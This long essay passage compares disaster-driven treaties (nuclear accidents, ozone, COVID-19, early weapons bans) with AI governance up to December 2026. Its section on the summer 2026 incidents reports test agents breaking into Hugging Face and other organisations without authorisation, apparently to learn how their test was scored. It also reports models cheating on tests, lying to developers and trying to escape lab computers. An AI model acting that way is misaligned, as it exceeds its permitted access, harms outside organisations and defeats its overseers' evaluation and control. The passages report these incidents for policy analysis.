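The accident transformed American regulation. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected its members' plants and used comparisons among them to pressure the weaker ones. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own plants, and in 1982 the IAEA began offering safety visits to countries that asked for them. Nobody pushed hard for a treaty. According to The Option Space, this was because no harm had crossed a border and the United States could correct the faults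 alone.

The accident still helped later. After Chernobyl, plant operators copied the American institute when they formed a worldwide association of their own.

The response to Fukushima is harder to explain. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to a nuclear station on Japan's Pacific coast, and three reactors melted down. Officials gave the accident the highest rating on the international scale, the same as Chernobyl's. The IAEA already existed, the cause was clear, and engineers knew how to protect reactors better. Yet the disaster led only to a non-binding action plan. The head of the agency had wanted regular international safety reviews of the world's reactors, but governments kept them voluntary.

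Some governments sought a binding change. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make older plants meet stricter standards where practicable. The parties met in February 2015, failed to agree on the amendment, and issued a declaration instead.

Two differences from 1986 probably explain most of this. Nearly all the serious harm was in Japan, so other governments had less reason to push for new rules. The easy treaties also existed already, and the remaining step was to require countries to rebuild their reactors in specific ways, which would be expensive. The United States, with one of the largest fleets of older plants, opposed the amendment.

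### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020. Its members agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted a text on 20 May 2025, five years and three months after the declaration. By then the disease had killed millions of people, with deaths in almost every country.

No government can sign the agreement yet, because negotiators postponed their hardest dispute to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs, and would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies made with them. People in poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines while richer countries bought up the supply. The agreement opens for signature only after the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopts the annex, according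 to PAHO (2025), WHO's office for the Americas. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

Almost seven years after the emergency began, the pandemic agreement is not yet binding on any country because its annex is unfinished. In a resolution reproduced by The World and Japan Database (2025), the Assembly asked for the annex by its May 2026 meeting, but negotiators missed that date. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, and governments now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds are due between January and March.

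COVID-19 produced one binding result. In June 2024 the Assembly amended the International Health Regulations, an existing set of rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. According to WHO (2025), the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. Changes to these rules avoid the slow process of collecting ratifications because they bind every member that does not reject them in time, though the United States rejected the 2024 amendments.

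After SARS, a respiratory disease, spread from China in 2003, governments revised these regulations in 2005. The revision was binding on nearly every country and greatly widened what they had to report. The Option Space treats the outbreak as one that brought no new binding treaty, because the regulations already existed. But a change to an old agreement can matter as much as a new one, and counting only new treaties makes governments look less responsive than they were.

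### Five conditions for a useful warning shot

People who work on AI policy often hope for a "warning shot", an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger danger believable. The Option Space looked at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone layer and COVID-19, with SARS and Ebola as earlier warnings, to see when such events had led to international agreements. It starts from the political scientist John Kingdon's idea that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide, and it lists five conditions of its own. The table, which draws largely on its account, compares the two cases on the points where they differ most.

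| Condition | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| An institution already exists | The IAEA | WHO |
| The cause is clear | Fallout traced to one Soviet reactor | Governments disputed the origin |
| Harm crosses borders | Yes | Yes |
| Political interests align | Soviet openness and Western pressure | Rivalry between the United States and China |
| Solutions are available | IAEA guidelines and drafting staff | No agreed way to share samples and vaccines |

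Neither Ypres nor Hiroshima met the conditions well. After Ypres, nobody doubted who had released the gas, and a ban needed only better wording, but the governments concerned were at war. After Hiroshima, there was no atomic agency, and the two most important governments wanted opposite things.

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging case. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Industry resisted controls for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of the substances it covers. The Option Space stresses that much was ready beforehand, since a UN body had been running talks and the chemical company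 DuPont expected to have substitutes and had dropped its opposition.

The case fits the five conditions less neatly than this suggests. When governments signed the protocol, scientists had not yet established what caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks relied on models of the whole atmosphere rather than on the hole. DuPont's substitutes were not ready to sell either, and the prospect of regulation gave it a reason to develop them, so a treaty can help produce a solution.

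More generally, the list has almost as many conditions as events, and with so few cases, several other lists would fit the results equally well. The Option Space chose events that are well documented and that people in AI policy already discuss, then drew its conditions from those same events, so nothing tests the conditions independently. It is also hard to tell whether political interests were aligned without looking at whether governments agreed. The newsletter acknowledges much of this and calls its findings "a rough map of what might matter".

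Other cases suggest that the first condition, an existing institution, may not be a requirement. No international body for ship safety existed when the *Titanic* sank, but Britain called a conference and thirteen countries signed a convention within two years. The First World War kept it from taking effect. Governments wrote the 1997 ban on landmines in fourteen months, partly by leaving the UN forum where every participant had a veto. Russia, China and the United States have not joined that ban. An existing institution seems to help when its members want an agreement, but its rules can let a single member block one.

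### Bullets, bombs and lasers

Governments have sometimes regulated weapons before they existed or before armies had used them widely. Lawyers call this *ex ante*, or pre-emptive, regulation. According to a University of Oxford seminar notice, Neil Renic, who researches the ethics and law of war, distinguishes it from rules made while a weapon is new and rules made after long use.

The oldest modern example concerns explosive bullets. The first exploded on hitting hard surfaces and were meant to blow up ammunition wagons. By 1867 a new version also exploded in soft targets, including people. Russia offered to give the bullets up if others did, and called a conference in St Petersburg the next year. The parties renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, which still allowed artillery shells. The ban applied only "in case of war among themselves", according to the text quoted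 by Finabel (2026), a body that promotes cooperation among European armies. Britain had wanted that limit. Nearly all of the nineteen parties were European, so Britain could still use the bullets in its colonial wars.

The declaration covered exploding bullets but not expanding ones. In the 1890s the British made an expanding bullet at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, because their new rifle left small wounds that often failed to stop an attacker. The first Hague conference banned expanding bullets in 1899, over British objections. General Sir John Ardagh told the delegates that a wounded European would stop fighting but a "savage" would not. Other governments liked the ban partly because they expected it to hurt mainly Britain.

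The same conference banned dropping explosives from balloons, but for only five years. Balloons drifted, so bombs could not be aimed from them, and the delegates thought steerable airships might soon be more accurate. By the second conference, in 1907, Germany, France and Italy had made progress in aviation and did not want to renew the ban. Britain had refused to join the first ban but now favoured extending it, because aircraft might threaten its navy. The delegates agreed to prohibit bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means".

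An Italian pilot dropped bombs on Libya in November 1911, and every major power in the First World War bombed enemy cities. Lawyers drafted rules for air warfare in 1923, but no government adopted them as a treaty. In 1932 President Hoover proposed abolishing bombers, which also failed, partly because countries could convert airliners into bombers. States did not agree on detailed treaty rules for air attacks on land targets until 1977, long after bombers had destroyed cities across Europe and Japan.

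States banned blinding lasers before any disaster. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban on lasers meant to blind soldiers, but most governments regarded such weapons as science fiction. With no victims to point to, the Red Cross compared the lasers to the gas that had blinded men in the First World War. Human Rights Watch lobbied in Washington. Early in 1995 two such weapons went on sale, and governments began to take them seriously. The US Department of Defense reversed its position that year and cancelled its own programme. States adopted the ban on 13 October 1995, and it had 110 ratifications as of July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

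The sales support Renic's qualification to the case for early rules in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He thinks a ban has the best chance when people expect a battle-ready version of the weapon soon. Before then, governments find the weapon hard to believe in, and later they may own it. One successful case is not much evidence, but the failure to renew the balloon ban also fits his view, since by 1907 three of the strongest air powers thought they were ahead.

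### Antarctica and outer space

Two Cold War treaties restricted military activity in places that no country had yet armed. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit or on the moon. There had been some warning before the space treaty, because an American nuclear test high above the Pacific damaged several satellites in 1962.

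Both treaties have largely held, though in 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. The superpowers gave up little because neither country needed military bases in Antarctica, and a missile launched from the ground could hit a city more reliably than a bomb in orbit. The 1967 treaty does not ban such missiles from passing through space, and it allows conventional weapons in orbit.

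### Which bans held, and what they cost

| Ban | Did it hold? | What states gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Mostly | A bullet of limited use, while keeping artillery shells |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Mostly | For Britain, a bullet it valued in colonial wars |
| Gas shells, 1899 | No | A weapon no army yet had |
| Bombing from balloons, 1899 | Expired, and the main air powers refused to renew it | Very little, since balloons could not aim |
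| Antarctica, 1959 | Yes | Bases that nobody needed |
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit, 1967 | So far | A poor substitute for missiles |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Mostly | One kind of laser, while keeping those used for aiming and measuring distance |

Governments gave up little of military value when they agreed to almost all of these bans, including the two that failed. Gas shells and aerial bombing later became useful, while blinding lasers and explosive bullets never offered armies much that other weapons did not. How little governments give up when they sign a ban is therefore a poor guide to whether it will last. They may also cheat on a ban that requires little of them, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

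Defenders of early rules reply that even a failed ban can be useful later. The bombing rules of 1923 never became law, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned air raids in Spain and China, and a Tokyo court used them in 1963 to judge the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The ban on explosive bullets made it easier to argue for one on expanding bullets. The argument has some merit, and the Geneva Protocol also borrowed from the gas declaration that had failed at Ypres. But any failure can count as groundwork for a later success if one waits long enough, and the later success came too late for people in the bombed cities.

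The ban on expanding bullets is the best evidence that an early ban can make a strong country give up a weapon it wants. Britain kept its bullet for eight years after the Hague conference and defended it as necessary to the empire. By 1907 the British government was more worried about its reputation and accepted the ban, although some officers still wanted to use the bullet.

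## AI agreements and AI incidents, 2013 to December 2026

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that governments can extend by agreeing to protocols on other weapons. In November 2013 its members decided to discuss autonomous weapons, and held the first meeting in Geneva the following May. The laser ban took nine years from the first proposal, while the talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a binding rule after thirteen years.

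An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), someone activates the weapon, which then attacks using sensor data and a stored description of its targets. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A drone that a pilot steers and fires remotely isn't an autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

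### Who wants a treaty on autonomous weapons

Most supporters want a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that people cannot adequately predict or control, ban those that target people, and restrict how armies use the rest. Their main legal argument is that soldiers must tell civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, and that a machine may be unable to make those judgements. It may also be hard to hold anyone responsible if a machine kills the wrong people.

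UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. More than 120 countries supported negotiating one, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025).

The same article names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that most often blocked negotiations. They have generally argued that the existing law of war is enough. That law does apply to autonomous weapons, so the dispute is about whether armies need more specific rules. China's position is less clear. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that a ban might cover very few real weapons.

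A few countries can stop the talks because the CCW decides by consensus, which gives each member a veto. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and in December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to three (Belarus, North Korea and Russia), with 15 abstentions. But the Assembly cannot order the CCW's members to negotiate.

The consensus rule makes it easy to stall, and campaigners blame it for much of the delay. But governments adopted the laser ban under the same rule once the United States had changed its position. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, but the countries best able to build the weapons would probably not join.

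### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. Before the seventh, in November 2026, a group of government experts had settled the elements of a possible agreement but not whether it should be binding. Campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to turn those elements into a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

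The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November after overnight negotiations. Governments gave the experts two years to develop an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing Swiss radio and television, reports that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". It also names the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules.

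*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had called for negotiations on a binding ban. The CCW has 128 members, so this was a large majority. A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. That number is higher partly because every UN member can vote there and because a vote for a resolution commits a government to very little.

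A News reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate watered down. The experts' task is more ambitious than before, because they now have to write a whole agreement rather than a list of elements, but every country that opposed binding rules in 2026 can still veto them in 2028.

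Governments have missed the UN's target of a treaty by the end of 2026. Even if the experts finish on time and recommend a protocol, it cannot take effect until six months after 20 states have consented to it. A binding rule could hardly be in force before 2029, more than fifteen years after the talks began.

Amnesty International's Carolyn Horn said before the conference that reports were growing of militaries testing and deploying autonomous weapons. On 30 September, the US defence chief, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). Renic thinks a ban is most likely to succeed shortly before a weapon is ready for battle. If he is right, the best time to ban some of these weapons may already have passed.

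### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Governments moved faster on civilian AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, began negotiating an AI convention in 2022 and adopted it on 17 May 2024. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States, took part in the talks, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Supporters call the convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

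The convention requires its parties to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must take stronger measures where harm is more likely or more serious, and must protect elections and other democratic institutions, as the Greek news site Newsbeast explains. They must also have suitable transparency rules, which can include telling people when AI produced what they are reading or watching.

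These duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or deal with the risks in another suitable way. The treaty therefore directly obliges governments, rather than AI developers, to act, and leaves them considerable freedom over how.

The exemptions are also broad:

| Area | What the convention requires |
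|---|---|
| National defence | Nothing, because defence is outside its scope |
| National security | Governments need not apply it, but must still respect international law |
| Research on AI that is not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The convention has no inspectors. Its parties report to one another on what they have done, so its verification is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention's weak system than to the CWC's.

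The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The signatories include the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Israel and Ukraine, and Armenia joined them on 28 January 2026, according to Report's *Armenia signs CoE's AI convention* (2026). The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it.

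The European Parliament approved the EU's membership by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but EU governments still had to give final approval, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. It is unclear whether five parties have ratified the convention, so it may not be in force yet. American ratification looks unlikely. The United States signed under President Biden, but his successor opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports.

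The Council of Europe's convention is evidence that governments can write a binding AI treaty in two years without a disaster first. They did so partly by leaving out defence and most unreleased systems, where agreement would have been much harder. Leaving out unreleased systems mattered in the summer of 2026, when the most serious incidents involved AI that companies were still testing.

### The incidents of summer 2026

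An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code, with little or no human help. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke without authorisation into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents had broken in mainly to find out how the test was scored.

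On 30 July Anthropic, another leading American AI company, disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. That month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer, and it paused the training of its most capable models.

These events were far smaller than Ypres or Chernobyl, but they were early public evidence that AI agents could attack real organisations without anyone telling them to, which people could previously dismiss as speculation. They plausibly count as what people in the AI debate call warning shots, whether or not they changed what governments did.

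### What governments did afterwards

The table counts days from 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began. None of these steps created a binding duty between states.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days | Evidence of a link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | About 60 | Strong, because the inquiry is about the Hugging Face attack |
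| 25 September | The White House announces a dialogue and an incident channel with China | 76 | Fairly good, because American officials listed uncontrollable agents among the threats |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a voluntary accord at the White House | 80 | Mainly its timing and subject |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes plans for the dialogue | 122 | Indirect, through its focus on serious incidents |
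| 19 November | Trump and Xi reportedly agree on human control of military decisions | 131 | Weak |

Employees also issued a letter in July. It did not legally bind companies or governments, and is better evidence of concern inside the industry than of any official response.

The American and Chinese governments prepared their dialogue in a twelve-hour meeting in New York on 20 September. The next day Bessent, who led the American side, said the two countries would work out shared procedures for critical threats. He named uncontrollable autonomous agents as one such threat, along with cyber and biological weapons held by non-state groups, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. The first threat closely matched the Hugging Face attack in July, but Bessent did not attribute the talks to that attack. Both governments had other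 reasons to talk, including their rivalry over AI and the approaching summit.

Four days later, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced the dialogue and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both on 26 September. In the texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries say only that they will "exchange views" on risks and benefits and set up the channel. Neither text limits what a company or an army may build. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

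*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration is therefore unlikely to be using its talks with China as the first stage of a treaty, though governments sometimes change their minds, as the Soviet Union did about chemical weapons inspections.

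The accord of 29 September was not a treaty, because it was between the White House and companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI each promised to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and assign responsibility to a board committee. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Super intelligence, or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI.

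The promises about controls and auditors fit both the problems that the incidents had exposed and what people in the industry had been asking for. Prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter regulation for weeks before the summit, and the incidents may have influenced the accord mainly by making those calls more persuasive. The two influences are difficult to separate.

On 30 September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the date of the confirmation alone is a poor guide to whether the summer's events prompted the investigation.

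China and Australia also agreed in November to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and uses, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. The announcement was part of a wider improvement in relations and covered trade and climate too, so there is little reason to attribute the dialogue to the incidents.

After Chernobyl, governments adopted two binding conventions in 153 days. By 4 December 2026, 146 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, the responses to it were still inquiries, promises and talks. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chernobyl did much more harm and the IAEA already had guidelines, but it shows that the response to the Hugging Face attack was quick only in producing announcements.

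### The incident channel and the 1963 hotline

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The nickname refers to the 1963 hotline. In both cases, two rivals wanted a quick way to prevent a misunderstanding, and neither had to give up a weapon.

The White House announced the AI channel 76 days after the Hugging Face attack began, while American and Soviet diplomats signed the hotline agreement 235 days after the Cuban crisis ended. The two delays do not measure the same thing, because the White House had announced only an intention, whereas the 1963 agreement was a binding document. Its technical annex set out the cable route, a back-up radio link and the equipment each side would provide. The hotline was working by 30 August 1963, 306 days after the crisis ended.

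| | 1963 hotline | 2026 incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Signed agreement, binding at once | Announcement by each government |
| Purpose | Messages between leaders in an emergency | Warnings about serious AI incidents |
| Equipment and staffing | Written into the agreement or left to each government to arrange | Not made public |
| What triggers a message | A leader's decision | Not made public |

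The lack of a defined trigger matters more for AI than it did in 1963. Kennedy and Khrushchev did not need a definition of an emergency, because each could decide when to write to the other. Officials using a channel for reporting incidents need to know which ones to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the White House has not said what would count, and that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning.

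The closer precedent is probably the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which specifies which releases a government must report and what the report must contain. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union had made a narrower promise to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. That agreement came eight years after the hotline, so the AI channel could gain similar rules later.

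Identifying what to report would be much harder under a reporting rule for AI than it was with missiles. In July, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. Until somebody discovered this, the US government could not have warned anyone that an American company had lost control of its agents. A channel between governments will therefore be of limited use unless companies detect incidents quickly and report them to their own governments first.

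It is also unclear whether officials would have used the channel for the Hugging Face attack. The company whose agents broke in was American, and the known target was not a Chinese organisation. At the September talks the Americans proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, and this attack might not have qualified.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods would be more useful for preventing incidents than a hotline, which helps only after something has gone wrong. Bessent also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

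### Human control of military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit to military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports two versions of this limit from the same interview. In one, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

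Under the second version, a commander could approve an offensive and then leave hundreds of drones to choose their own targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American government has not said whether a person would have to confirm each attack or only approve the operation as a whole.

No written statement from the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. China's foreign ministry said the two countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention any limit on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. On the same day, however, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a written joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump,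 Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

Officials on both sides can still cite an oral understanding if they want to slow down a risky project, and later negotiators can build on it. But other governments know about this one mainly through an American minister's television interview, and the Chinese account is much vaguer. If either army ignored it, the other could not point to an agreed text.

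The summer's incidents probably had little to do with the new understanding. It extends to other operations an idea Xi had already accepted in November 2024, when he agreed with President Biden that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The incidents also involved companies' agents rather than armies. In the CNBC interview, as Frudd quotes it, Bessent blamed AI attacks on Chinese models and called them dangerous, but the models in the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents were American.

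American policy on autonomous weapons that week is another reason for caution. Bessent spoke on 20 November, and by early the next morning American diplomats in Geneva had helped block a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The two positions are compatible if "human involvement" means approving a major operation, because the Geneva talks are about how a weapon selects each target, but they are much harder to reconcile if it covers any military decision.

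Trump has since sent mixed signals about going further. He said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also said he would oppose rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators will find it hard to specify which decisions a human must make.

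The US and Chinese governments had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the dialogue turn to what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned or produced any agreement. As of 4 December, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again later in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

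## Should AI rules wait for a disaster?

People who work on AI policy disagree about whether governments can or should make binding rules before a disaster. Some want governments to stop the most advanced AI development now. Others doubt that worldwide rules are possible until a crisis forces governments to agree, and many of them want treaties and institutions ready for that moment. Sceptics of early regulation worry that rules written before the dangers are clear will control the wrong things.

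### Stopping before a disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to halt the race to build superintelligence, AI smarter than any human. They made their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A companion page, *Will there be warning shots?*, explains why they would not wait for an accident to persuade people.

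They think a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first and give people a chance to shut it down. Any AI disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and might not lead them to fear a stronger one. The danger also need not grow in proportion to an AI's ability.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from an accident. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and six of the next seven spacecraft sent to land on the moon succeeded. But when an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it.

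By August 2025, models had cheated on tests, lied to their developers and tried to escape from laboratory computers. The companion page describes the world's response as roughly "a collective shrug". That now looks too strong, given the Senate inquiry and OpenAI's pause in training after the incidents of summer 2026. But no government accepted a binding limit, so the description is more accurate about rules than about attention.

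The main difficulty with their proposal is that governments may refuse it. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that no major power will restrict its own AI development while its adversaries may be developing AI openly or in secret. The early weapons bans give this some support, because states gave up little when they accepted most of them, whereas a halt would require the United States and China to give up something both value highly. At the UN Security Council in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express.

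Supporters of early action can reply that rivals have cooperated against shared dangers before. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* cites the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation, and suggests that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get the two countries to negotiate. That is a good reason to try, but negotiating is much easier than halting an industry. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* offers a less demanding version, in which states would commit now to stopping only if AI became dangerous enough. They would then have to agree on when that point had come, probably while their own companies insisted it had not.

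If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, the historical delays hardly matter, because nobody would be left to negotiate a treaty afterward. Anyone who thinks they are probably wrong still has to decide how much risk of that outcome to accept.

### A crisis as the way out of deadlock

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, argues that global rules have failed because of conflicting interests rather than a lack of foresight. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home, so it has little reason to accept foreign limits. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Many other countries care more about getting the technology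 than about restraining it.

The paper argues that a crisis could change this by making the consequences of inaction worse and weakening the people who would normally block an agreement. It does not present a crisis as desirable, but compares three past crises to find out which kinds lead to useful rules.

| Crisis | Harm | Rules and institutions that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Asset values fell by more than $2 trillion | The Financial Stability Board and the Basel III standards for banks |
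| WannaCry, 2017, an attack that locked computers and demanded ransom | More than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Stronger British cyber-response bodies, but little internationally |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | More than 7 million officially recorded deaths | Little lasting machinery for handling similar threats |

Wilkinson and colleagues expect an AI failure in banking or the power supply to produce better rules than one whose cause governments dispute. They base this on a comparison of the financial crisis with COVID-19. The financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, regulators understood how it was spreading, and central banks already had the power to act. With COVID-19, governments argued over the origin, experts became political targets, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

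The three cases show that crises can change how governments regulate, but they are weaker evidence that crises produce treaties. Basel III is a set of standards that national regulators choose to apply, and the Financial Stability Board's decisions do not legally bind its members. According to the paper, WannaCry helped clarify which computer systems states should leave alone, but UN experts had already agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015, two years before the attack. The Indian Express reports that their next round of talks, in 2016 and 2017, ended in deadlock. Chernobyl, which the paper mentions only briefly, is a much better example of a crisis that led to binding rules.

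Relying on a crisis to produce rules also means relying on it to be the right size. A small one may change nothing, as was the case with most AI incidents before 2026, and one large enough to overcome every objection might do permanent damage. The authors answer that they are predicting how governments will behave, and that the sensible response is to prepare. They warn that governments that wait without preparing will still get rules, but probably bad ones.

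That answers the charge of recklessness, but the prediction is still hard to test. The Hugging Face attack, four months after the paper, may have helped bring about the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, which fits the theory. The attack produced no binding rules, though a defender of the theory could say the harm was too small. The Council of Europe's AI convention is better evidence against the prediction because governments wrote it without a disaster, but it doesn't cover defence, where the deadlock is worst.

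### Having the treaty ready

Chatham House's main practical suggestion is that officials draft an "off-the-shelf" treaty before their governments are ready to sign it. The draft would settle the main duties, the technical language and the general approach to compliance. It would have separate parts, so that after an attack with an AI-designed germ, for example, governments could adopt the part on biological weapons before agreeing on the rest. Existing organisations would do as much of the enforcement as possible.

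Wilkinson and colleagues' model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which governments agreed to phase down a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. An American-led draft had been ready for years. Having the text saved time once governments wanted an agreement, but the long delay before that also shows that a draft cannot make governments want one.

The paper also recommends formal emergency duties for government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models. Companies would build ways to shut systems down quickly, and allied experts would investigate incidents together so that their governments could give the same public account of the cause. Officials would rehearse all these steps.

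Others have proposed similar preparations in a different order. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes a slowdown first, to allow time to set up independent testing, shared emergency procedures and checks against secret AI development. Companies would start with voluntary pledges, and governments would later turn these into binding rules with an international body to enforce them. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes starting with a treaty instead. A core group of countries could adopt the treaty's first detailed protocol and improve it over time, although the protocol should eventually apply to everyone.

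The Indian Express prefers several layers of rules to a single treaty. National laws would bind the leading companies, models with certain capabilities would need testing before release, and companies would have to report cross-border incidents. Only the most capable systems would face inspections like the IAEA's. The newspaper stresses that this could not work without China, whose freely downloadable models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America.

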